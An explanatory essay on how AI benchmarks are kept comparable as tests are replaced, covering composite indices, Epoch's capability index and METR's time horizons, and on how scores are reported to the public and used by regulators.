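Keeping a benchmark's items private makes it much harder for a model to remember or look up the answers, and OpenAI now recommends that developers pay experts to write private tests. A developer can still train a model on thousands of similar tasks, which the makers of ARC-AGI suspect happened with their grid puzzles.

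## Keeping one scale while the tests change

When researchers replace an outdated benchmark, they can't directly compare new scores with old ones. A model might score 95% on the old test and 49% on its replacement, and plotting both scores as one series would show a sharp drop even though the model hadn't changed. To track progress over several years, researchers need a scale that outlasts any single test. They have tried averaging many tests into one number, estimating statistically how much harder one test is than another, and choosing units or tasks that they can extend as models improve.

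### An average whose contents change

A composite index averages scores from several benchmarks into one number. Artificial Analysis publishes a well-known one, the Intelligence Index, which OpenAI included in its charts when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. Version 5 of the index, from October 2026, has nine benchmarks in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter of the total.

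| Category | Benchmark | What the model does | Weight | Private |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge work | AA-Briefcase | produces files for 91 office tasks | 15% | yes |
| Knowledge work | AutomationBench-AA | carries out 657 tasks in business software | 5% | yes |
| Knowledge work | GDP.pdf | answers questions about long documents | 5% | no |
| Coding | FrontierCode 2.0 | changes the code of open-source projects | 15% | yes |
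| Coding | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | works in a computer's command line | 10% | no |
| Science | Terminal-Bench-Science 0.1 | does scientific tasks in a command line | 15% | no |
| Science | CritPt v2, hard subset | solves research problems in physics | 10% | yes |
| General | AA-Omniscience | recalls facts, and loses credit for inventing them | 15% | yes |
| General | HLE-Diamond | answers 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 10% | no |

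Artificial Analysis also lists 14 legacy tests that no longer count toward the index. Besides the exams named earlier, they include LiveCodeBench and earlier versions of tests that the index still uses, such as Terminal-Bench 2.1. The equal weights are a convention, and a company that only wants help with programming has no reason to weight coding the same as physics and factual recall.

Private tests now account for 60% of the index. When version 5 came in, the score of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model, fell from 55 to 46. The fall does not measure how much the model had memorised the old public tests, because Artificial Analysis changed the tasks at the same time as it made more of them private. Harder tasks, or kinds of work the model is worse at, would lower its score even if it had memorised nothing.

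Comparing the index's private tests with its public ones would not separate these causes either, because the private tests include most of the office work and factual recall. Researchers would need new private items of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones, like those Zhang, Da and colleagues wrote for GSM8K.

The change of version also makes it misleading to compare scores from different months. GPT-6 Astra scored 61 on the index when it came out in September. In late November, the leading models were about tied at 62, according to Zvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, with Claude Fable 5.2 ahead only at its most expensive setting. If the new version lowered Astra's score by as much as Kimi's, the real gain over those two months was closer to ten points than one.

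An index can keep a continuous record if its publisher runs the older models on the new tests and recalculates their scores. This works only while the old models are still available. Past scores also change each time, because the recalculated scores measure the old models on the tasks that matter now, which may not be the ones their developers were working on.

### Linking tests through the models that took them

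Epoch AI's composite score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, allows for some tests being harder than others. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which Epoch AI wrote with researchers from Google DeepMind, explains the method. It gives every model a capability, C, and every benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. The predicted score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

On a graph this is an S-shaped curve. A model scores about 0% when its capability is far below the benchmark's difficulty, 50% when the two are equal, and almost 100% when its capability is far above. The slope controls how quickly scores climb in between.

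This formula accounts for the scores of 95% and 49% in the example. Suppose both tests have a slope of 1, and the old one has a difficulty of 0 and the new one a difficulty of 3. A model with a capability of 2.94 is 2.94 above the old test's difficulty, so it scores 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−2.94)), or 95%. It is 0.06 below the new test's difficulty, so it scores 49% there. If the next model has a capability of 3.94, it will score 98% on the old test and 72% on the new one. The same improvement adds 3 points to the old test's score and 23 to the new one's, which is why progress seems to stop when a test is saturated.

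The formula comes from item response theory, in which the curve gives the chance that a person of a given ability answers a single question correctly. In its simplest form, without slopes, it is the formula behind Elo ratings in chess, with the question as the opponent. Epoch AI has to treat a whole benchmark as if it were one question, because results for individual questions are often unavailable. As a result, splitting a benchmark in half would make it count double.

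Nobody can observe capabilities or difficulties, so a program estimates them all together. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them until the predicted scores match the published ones as closely as possible. Many sets of numbers fit equally well, because adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty, for example, changes none of the predictions. Epoch AI therefore fixed one benchmark, a set of pronoun puzzles called WinoGrande, at a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI has since switched to a different scale, which moved GPT-5 from about 2.7 to 150 although the model hadn't changed.

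The method needs models that have taken more than one test. If no model took both the old test and the new one, it can put the two tests on the same scale only through other tests that link them. Epoch AI excluded every model with scores on three or fewer benchmarks, which left 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores. That is about a fifth of the scores there would be if every model had taken every benchmark.

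The models that link two tests should also score in the middle on both. On a test with a slope of 1, the difference between 98% and 99% corresponds to 0.7 units of capability. The leading models improved by about 0.55 units a year, so one faulty question in a hundred could look like more than a year of progress. At the other extreme, few models have done well yet on the newest and hardest tests, and Epoch AI thinks its method probably overestimates their difficulty as a result.

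Epoch AI's predictions explain on average 71% of the variation in actual scores for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40. Epoch AI fitted its curves to these same scores, so the figures probably overstate how well the method would predict a missing score. Smola used a different method to predict withheld scores in BenchPress, another mostly empty table, and his predictions were hardly better than guessing the average.

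A single score also doesn't show what a model is good at. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports an ECI of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol. When Epoch AI calculated the index from software engineering tests alone, Fable 5.1 led Astra by 167 to 164. A high ECI doesn't show whether a model is good enough for a job, either. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two with the highest ECI, met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

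### Human working time as a unit

METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes people. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes with a given success rate, usually 50%. Models usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays skilled people, with about five years of experience on average, to do software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks as quickly as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its successes, with the logarithm of the human time as the difficulty. With a slope of 1, the curve simplifies to

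chance of success = h ÷ (h + t)

where h is the model's horizon and t is the time a person needs. A model with a horizon of two hours would complete a one-hour task 67% of the time and an eight-hour task 20% of the time. Its 80% horizon, the length of task it completes four times out of five, would be 30 minutes.

A horizon is an average over very different tasks. GPT-5's was 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, the model always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

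The advantage over the ECI is that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to do it, so it can place a new task on the scale before any model has tried it. GPT-2 and GPT-5 therefore have scores in the same unit, with GPT-2's at about two seconds. The two scales agree fairly well. Epoch AI used about 60% of METR's models to fit a formula that converts ECI scores into horizons, then tested it on the rest. The formula explained 85% of the variation in their horizons on a logarithmic scale. For single benchmarks with enough data, the typical figure was 62%.

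METR's scale also stops working when models solve its hardest tasks. It estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The hardest tasks in the set took people about 30 hours, and the model solved some of them, so few tasks were left to show its limits. Joel Becker of METR said in Timothy B. Lee's *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) that adding or removing a single task might have moved the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. In May, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

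The obvious remedy is to add longer tasks, but timing people on them is expensive. METR pays at least $50 an hour, so one attempt at a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and few experienced programmers can take a month off to do it. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, says in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that human times are guessed rather than measured more often for long tasks than for short ones. The times also depend on who does the work. On tasks taken from the maintenance of METR's code, METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it hired.

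METR has changed its tasks before while keeping the same scale. In January 2026 it moved to a larger set and recalculated the horizons of 14 of its 33 models. METR (2026) reports that the new estimates mostly fell within the earlier confidence intervals. It left out the other 19 models partly because some were no longer available and because GPT-2 and GPT-3 would have needed large changes to the harness.

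In November 2026 METR extended the scale again. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. In another, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Some of the abilities tested kept improving exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding.

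An hour is a fixed unit, but tasks that take people longer are not always harder for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take people about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

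The horizon also applies only to tasks like METR's, which have clear instructions and automatic grading. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on their own at 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and at 35% of those that would take four to eight. That implies a horizon of a few hours, well below METR's estimate for a model released eight months earlier. Both the human times and the success rates are estimates, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success rose far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict.

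### Tasks that researchers can make harder

Some researchers have looked for a type of task that they can make almost arbitrarily difficult without changing the rules. Epoch AI and METR tried this with MirrorCode. The model gets a program's documentation and a copy it can run, but not the source code, and has to write a program that behaves exactly like the original. The originals could range from utilities of ten lines to projects of tens of millions of lines, such as the Linux kernel.

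Tom Adamczewski, who developed the benchmark, said on the Epoch AI podcast that models had already solved many of the early tasks before it came out. The largest program the models could definitely reproduce converted text files into web pages and had about 16,000 lines in the original. He guessed that this would take an experienced programmer several weeks without AI. On programs of roughly 100,000 lines, the best models made substantial progress but did not finish, even after producing up to a billion tokens. Adamczewski thought they probably would finish with a larger budget.

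MirrorCode's scale is the size of the original program, which anyone can measure without timing people. But size is only a rough guide to difficulty, since a long program may be repetitive and a short one may depend on a clever algorithm. The instructions are also unusually complete, because the model can compare its program's output with the original's at any time to check how much is left to do. A high score would show that AI can build large software to an exact specification, but many software projects have no such specification.

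FrontierMath: Open Problems consists of problems that no mathematician has solved. The person who contributes a problem also writes a program to check proposed solutions, which is possible when, for example, the problem asks for an object with certain properties. Greg Burnham, who reviews the problems, says that the hard part is finding ones that are unsolved, interesting and checkable, and that AI is not very good at finding them.

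A benchmark of open mathematics problems needs no human baseline, and models cannot score by memorising published solutions, because there are none. One problem may have defeated specialists for decades, while another may be open because few people have tried it, so the number of problems solved doesn't measure how far a model has advanced. Each solution is better understood as a dated event whose importance mathematicians can judge for themselves.

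### Whether "faster" means anything

The same difficulty may affect every scale in this field. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that they all rank models roughly but do not measure the distances between them. A thermometer does measure distances, since going from 10°C to 20°C is the same increase as going from 20°C to 30°C. Anyone who says that AI progress has sped up is comparing distances, so they need a scale on which one unit always means the same amount of improvement.

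Benchmark scores do not have this property, because benchmark makers decide how many easy and hard items to include. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* (Lizka, 2026) gives the example of a model gaining 20 points on the 300 problems in FrontierMath's original tiers. The model may have become a much better mathematician, or it may have learned one skill that 60 similar problems required.

Human working time is a real unit, but Lewis shows that the amount of progress still depends on whether it is measured in minutes or in doublings. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6 had one of 719 minutes. The step between them accounts for 59% of all progress up to Opus 4.6 if measured in minutes, but about 9% if measured in doublings since GPT-2's two seconds. Lewis finds the 59% figure absurd and suggests that people take exponentially longer on tasks as the tasks get harder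 for them. If so, an exponential rise in the time horizon may reflect a steady rise in ability.

In the ECI, the distances come from assuming that scores on every test follow the same S-shaped curve. Other curves fit the data about equally well, though Lewis grants that choosing another would hardly change the broad picture. He is more worried about the tests themselves. In Epoch AI's data, the leading models improved by 0.35 units a year before April 2024 and 0.69 afterwards. Around that time, developers were moving to models that reason at length before answering, and researchers were writing many new tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that tests from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, so part of the acceleration could come from giving models more of the tests that suited them. He calls his evidence far from conclusive,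 since the new tests may just be better at telling models apart, which the formula allows for.

Epoch AI compared four measures of capability and found a clear acceleration in several of them around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. The measures were built in different ways, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it would normally be because they draw heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and developers can train models most effectively. Epoch AI warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much. Lewis adds that METR's trend bends at about the point where its short tasks give way to longer ones, so the time horizon may share the distortion. Lizka similarly argues that combining twenty related benchmarks may give only three independent observations.

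Epoch AI's method for detecting such changes is also imprecise. When its researchers simulated a doubling in the speed of progress, the method usually detected it within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, it falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average.

A statistical reply is to build tests whose questions all have the same slope. Item response theory then gives a scale with equal steps, because each step multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same amount on every question. Lewis accepts the mathematics but objects that the scale measures how well a model answers the questions, and that someone with twice the odds of solving a maths problem is not necessarily twice as good at mathematics.

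A more hopeful reply comes from the history of temperature. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers disagreed, and neither liquid expands quite evenly, but scientists still arrived at a true scale by improving their theories and instruments together. Lewis thinks AI measurement might develop the same way, but that it would be harder, because the existing measures differ far more than thermometers did and there are few fixed points to check them against, as the freezing and boiling points of water were for thermometers.

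Researchers can also avoid measuring distances. Lizka recommends recording when models first reach particular milestones, and comparing how many months one group of models lags behind another. Both methods need only a reliable order and dates. Lewis prefers economic measures, such as what people will pay for a better model, because people care about them directly. But these measures are slow to reflect changes in what AI can do, and they depend on much else besides.

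The dispute matters for a prominent claim of November 2026. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's index of benchmarks, the speedup was 1.9 times (interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). That interval covers statistical noise, but not the possibility that a point on the index now represents less progress than it used to. METR warned that the index might exaggerate the improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, so outsiders cannot test how much the result depends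 on the choice of scale.

OpenAI's account of its own research is easier to interpret. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour tasks alone in March and 46% in October. These are one company's estimates of its own work, but they are shares of real tasks, so a reader can understand the change without a scale of general capability.

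## What the public learns from scores that keep changing

Most people hear about AI progress from news stories, whose numbers come from developers and ranking sites. A benchmark score means little unless readers know the harness used to run the test, the margin of error and roughly what the questions were, and these details often don't reach them.

### How a score becomes a headline

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The release announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, opened by stating that the model "saturates ARC-AGI-3 with a 99.9% score". That score came from OpenAI's own harness. ARC Prize published it the same day, alongside the 62.7% that Astra scored in the standard harness.

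Like many other outlets, The Next Web (2026) printed Astra's 99.9% next to the 7.8% that GPT-5.6 Sol had scored in the standard harness. Two days later, it published *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, in which Constantin (2026) acknowledged that the site had made this faulty comparison too.

The correction's headline went too far in the other direction, because the score in the standard harness had also risen by 55 points, and that rise came from the model.

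Some journalists avoided the mistake from the start. On launch day, Buntz (2026) put both results in the headline, *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explained the difference in everyday terms and warned against quoting the 99.9% without a caveat. This was easy to do because ARC Prize had published the two scores side by side, with labels.

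The claim about AGI also became firmer in a news headline. Axios' headline, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), attributed the claim to the company. According to the article, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, personally believed the company had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified. Business Standard noted that OpenAI's launch materials did not formally make the claim.

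Some of the missing information was never in the announcement. *Evaluation Cards* covers 180 cases in which both a developer and an outside evaluator had published a score for the same model on the same benchmark. The developers' records contained none of the basic settings needed to repeat the test, and the outside evaluators' records contained 16.6% of them on average. The developers' records may look emptier than they should because the data were partly collected by automated tools, which can miss a setting mentioned in a footnote. Journalists also have little to check a score against, because only one party had published a result for 98.2% of the model-benchmark pairs in the collection.

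Ranking sites lose detail because they combine many results into one number. In November 2026 PYMNTS, a business news site, reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had topped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index with a score of 65 and that the frontier had "changed hands again". The opening of the story didn't include the tasks the model did better on, the size of its lead over Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, or a margin of error. It also left out that the tests behind the index had changed in October.

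A headline can also change what a percentage refers to. Humanity's First Exam, Google DeepMind's test of easy questions, came out on 24 November. Four days later, Faisal (2026) wrote in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* that even the best model fails nearly 8% of the time. That figure comes from the strictest score, which divides the 544 questions into 136 families of four similar ones and requires consistent success within a family. GPT-6.2 Astra got 92.4% on it. A model that answers each question correctly 98% of the time, with independent mistakes, gets four in a row right about 92% of the time (0.98⁴). On a single attempt, the five best models in the study by Kelly and colleagues failed only 2% to 4% of the time. Faisal explains the consistency rule later in the article, but a reader who stops at the headline learns only that the best models "still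 fail". Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* mentions significant progress on the test over the previous six months.

### Four ways that changing tests can mislead

**A harder test can make progress look reversed.** GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU in 2024 and 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam early the next year. The model had not become worse; the new exam's organisers had used it to filter out questions it could answer. In January, the University of Sydney (2026) published an article with a headline saying that AI was failing the exam. The article explained how the organisers had chosen the questions and added that "the low scores were the point". A month later, the best model answered nearly half of the questions correctly. The title of Sandle (2026), *AI has passed the test but not the exam*, draws a similar contrast between older tests and the new one.

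**An old test makes progress look stalled.** Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) reported "minimal progress" on most of the roughly 50 benchmarks analysed for the yearly AI Index. The best ImageNet program reached 91% in 2021 and gained only 0.1 points in 2022, the year ChatGPT came out. Vanessa Parli, who helps to oversee the Index, explained that the tests had run out of room for improvement and called for new ones. Someone who saw only these scores could have concluded that AI itself had stopped improving.

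MMLU scores also changed little as models improved. Lee reports scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 in 2023 and 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024. He puts the practical ceiling at about 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. But METR's time horizon rose from 4 minutes to 40 between GPT-4 and OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024.

**Companies stop reporting a test just as models pass it.** In 2025 GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% on MMLU, slightly above the 89.8% given for human experts, and by April 2026, according to Lee, companies had stopped reporting the test. Developers have little reason to advertise a benchmark on which their competitors do equally well. But news that models had matched experts across 57 subjects would have meant more to most people than a two-point gain on a newer test.

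AI companies advertise when their model is the first to saturate a difficult benchmark. OpenAI's announcement of Astra named three that the model had saturated: ARC-AGI-3, the hardest tier of FrontierMath, and ExploitBench, which tests hacking. Benchmarks that several models pass at about the same time are more likely to disappear without notice.

A benchmark's label can suggest more than its questions measure, as with GPQA's reputation as a "PhD-level" test. In August 2026 CollectivIQ (2026), a company that combines answers from several language models, announced a score of 96.4% on GPQA Diamond, "26 percentage points above the human PhD baseline". That implies a baseline of about 70%, but experts scored 65% in the original study. Multiple-choice questions also don't test the years of research that make up most of a PhD. OpenAI had gone further in 2025, when it marketed GPT-5 as a "team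 of PhD-level experts in your pocket".

ARC-AGI includes its goal in its name. In spring 2026, Semafor reported that the third version would, according to its makers, warn when "true artificial general intelligence arrives". When GPT-6 Astra saturated it, ARC Prize pointed out that it had never regarded this as proof of AGI. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, called the result impressive but not proof of AGI, "despite the name of the task" (*Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). ARC Prize had been careful in what it said, but a benchmark's name reaches many more people than its documentation does.

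### Why a saturated test can still be informative

Greg Burnham of Epoch AI argued on the organization's podcast that people worry too much about saturation. He said that even a benchmark on which models score 100% on the day of its release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a definite list of things that AI can do. He also said that around 2019 it was not clear that scores correlated with anything, whereas the tests that get the most attention now cover more meaningful tasks. Benchmarks may answer a shrinking share of people's questions about AI, but they provide more information in total than before.

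His colleague Tom Adamczewski is less enthusiastic, but suggested that anyone who complains about flawed benchmarks should imagine having none. Both men build benchmarks for a living, so they have an interest in defending them. Their argument is still sound for people who know what a test contained. But if a journalist reports only that "AI has saturated another benchmark", the reader doesn't learn what AI can now do.

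Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you*, from October 2026, shows AI's progress through how tests have been replaced. It starts with GSM8K and invites readers to try some of the problems. In 2021 OpenAI gave these problems to a group of children aged nine to 12, who scored 60%, while its model scored 55%. OpenAI's researchers were delighted to have come so close. The paper that introduced GSM8K does not include this comparison with children. The story then moves to 2023, when OpenAI's best model scored 700 out of 800 on the mathematics part of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, then to high-school competitions, and finally to problems that no person had solved.

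Mathematics is unusually easy to present this way, because most readers have taken school tests and have some sense of which are harder. They have no such sense of how two versions of a test for coding agents differ.

### What people make of scores

There is little direct evidence of how the public understands benchmark scores. There seems to be no published experiment in which people see one test replace another and say what they conclude about AI. The claim that replacing benchmarks hides progress therefore rests on cases like those above, which show how a reader could be misled but not how many readers are.

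Polls ask about AI in general rather than about benchmark scores. In a January 2026 Fox News poll, described in RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 59% said AI was moving too quickly and 6% said too slowly. People who think AI is moving too quickly are unlikely to think it has stalled, so the belief that it has stalled is probably not widespread in the United States. But people may judge AI's speed from using it or from news about jobs, not from scores. About half of American adults used chatbots by February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

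People also disagree about whether AI reasons as well as humans. In a mid-2026 survey, YouGov (2026) found that 47% of Americans aged 45 and over thought AI was worse than people at reasoning and thinking, compared with 38% of younger adults. Among the younger group, 48% thought it was as good or better. YouGov didn't ask whether respondents had heard of benchmarks, so the results can't show whether the sceptics were unaware of AI's high exam scores or unconvinced by them.

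Psychological experiments give some indirect evidence of how the public reads AI scores. Hong and Henrich (2026), in *Chance neglect in performance judgments*, asked 1,387 people in China and the United States to judge practices with a known chance of succeeding by luck, such as predicting the sex of an unborn child. Many participants underestimated how often guessing succeeds or ignored it. Readers who do the same with AI scores would overrate weak results on multiple-choice tests. GPT-2 scored 32.4% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%. If a model knows a share k of the answers and guesses the rest, its score is k + (1 − k)/4. On that assumption, GPT-2 knew only about 10% of the answers.

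People also make errors because they judge AI as they would a person. *Human Learning about AI* (2024) reports experiments in which people took an AI's failures on questions easy for humans, and its successes on questions hard for humans, as strong evidence of what else it could do. If newspaper readers reason the same way, rising scores on Humanity's Last Exam would make them too optimistic, and Humanity's First Exam would make them too pessimistic.

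*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024) describes why such errors matter. Suppose one model can do only basic arithmetic, and its users notice this and ask it nothing else. Another model is better on every question, but its users overestimate it and give it tasks it cannot do. The better model then makes more mistakes in practice. Both papers are about how people generalise from individual answers, so applying their findings to published scores is a guess.

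Research on journalism also contains little about scores. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) reviews earlier studies of AI coverage and finds their results somewhat inconclusive. Those studies mostly sort articles by topic, tone or the risks they mention, which cannot show whether an article reported a score correctly. Researchers also differ on how credulous the coverage is. Besides Nielsen's criticism, Baack and colleagues cite a study by Magalhães and Smit of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil. It found that the papers did not necessarily add to the hype, and that they treated AI's impact as inevitable but its course as disputed.

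Without data, researchers who model this process have to make assumptions. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market for AI with one news outlet, which has six headlines per round to fill, not counting those on critical incidents. Large score gains, a new leader, saturation and less serious incidents all compete for these six places. This is a plausible picture of a newsroom, but it is an assumption of the simulation and not a finding about real newsrooms.

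### How officials use benchmarks

The EU's AI Act uses benchmarks to help identify models that pose a systemic risk, but it doesn't name any. Article 51 refers only to "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", and the European Commission can add indicators and benchmarks as the technology develops. The Act also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, so computing power may decide more cases than benchmark scores do.

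The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose AI models". Benchmarks are fairly good at comparing models in this way, but only if the test still separates them. On MMLU, where India's Sarvam-105B scored about the same as GPT-4.1, many models would match the most advanced. On a new test where every model scores near zero, all of them would match too. Officials therefore have to keep changing their benchmarks, and a developer could dispute its classification by pointing to a different test.

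Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*, notes that Europe has no check before a model's release and that the American review of Astra was voluntary. Officials may therefore test a model after its developer's scores have made the news.

Two reports written partly for policymakers treat scores differently. The International AI Safety Report 2026, by international experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, uses "evaluation gap" to mean that results from tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in practice. The AI Index 2026 instead compares the best scores with human baselines. These comparisons are easy to grasp, but Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that most human baselines are not rigorous or transparent enough to support claims of "super-human" performance. MMLU's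 figure for experts, for example, is partly a guess.

People who use scores at work seem to know many of these limits. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 of them in September 2024 for *More than Marketing?* (2024): three in policy, eight who develop or invest in products, and eight in research. All used benchmarks to compare models, and a bad score was more likely to rule a model out than a good score was to get it approved. For researchers, beating the previous best was often enough. Those in policy and product development also needed to know whether a model was good enough for its purpose, and most did not think benchmarks could show this. One engineer compared a score to body weight, which is useful for following one person from week to week but not for comparing the health of two people.

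The interviewees all lived in the United States, and Hardy and colleagues found some of them through professional contacts and social media. Only three worked in policy, too few to show how officials in general read scores.

### Reporting practices that would help

When publishers replace a test, they can run the same models on the old and new tests for a while and publish both results. Readers who see GPT-4o's 88.7% on the old test beside its 2.7% on the new one can tell that the test changed, not the model. ARC Prize's two labelled scores for each model likewise show readers when the harness changed. The main drawback is that a single run of a test like ARC-AGI-3 can cost tens of thousands of dollars.

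Publishers often calculate a margin of error that readers never see. Lee found METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, by moving his cursor over a dot on METR's website. People who share a picture of such a chart can easily leave out the range. David Rein of METR reminded people on Twitter that the measurement was "extremely noisy". Printing the range next to the number, in the same size of type, would make it harder to leave out.

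A few sample questions can show what a test is about faster than a description can. Google's launch post for Humanity's First Exam includes a question that asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign, and Google released about a fifth of the test's questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) calls for evaluators to publish results for every question, so that officials can inspect what a benchmark measures. This conflicts with keeping questions private to prevent contamination. A publisher could release a small sample at first and the rest when it retires the test.

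*Evaluation Cards* has a field for whether a benchmark is still in use, outdated or replaced. It was empty for all 635 benchmarks in the collection, partly because the field is new and depends on developers to fill it in. Publishers could state a rule for retiring a test, for example when its margin of error is larger than the gaps between the five best models, or when an audit finds too many faulty items. The publisher would then issue a closing note with the final scores, the human baseline and the date a model first passed that baseline. Journalists could report on the note, whereas now a test usually just disappears.

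*Evaluation Cards* also puts warnings into plain language. Its summary for non-specialists replaces a list of missing settings with the sentence "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." In interviews with 12 people, those in policy all said they needed clear conclusions because they had little time to piece together technical details. Their reactions to the tool were mostly positive, but the paper does not systematically test whether such warnings change what readers conclude from a score.
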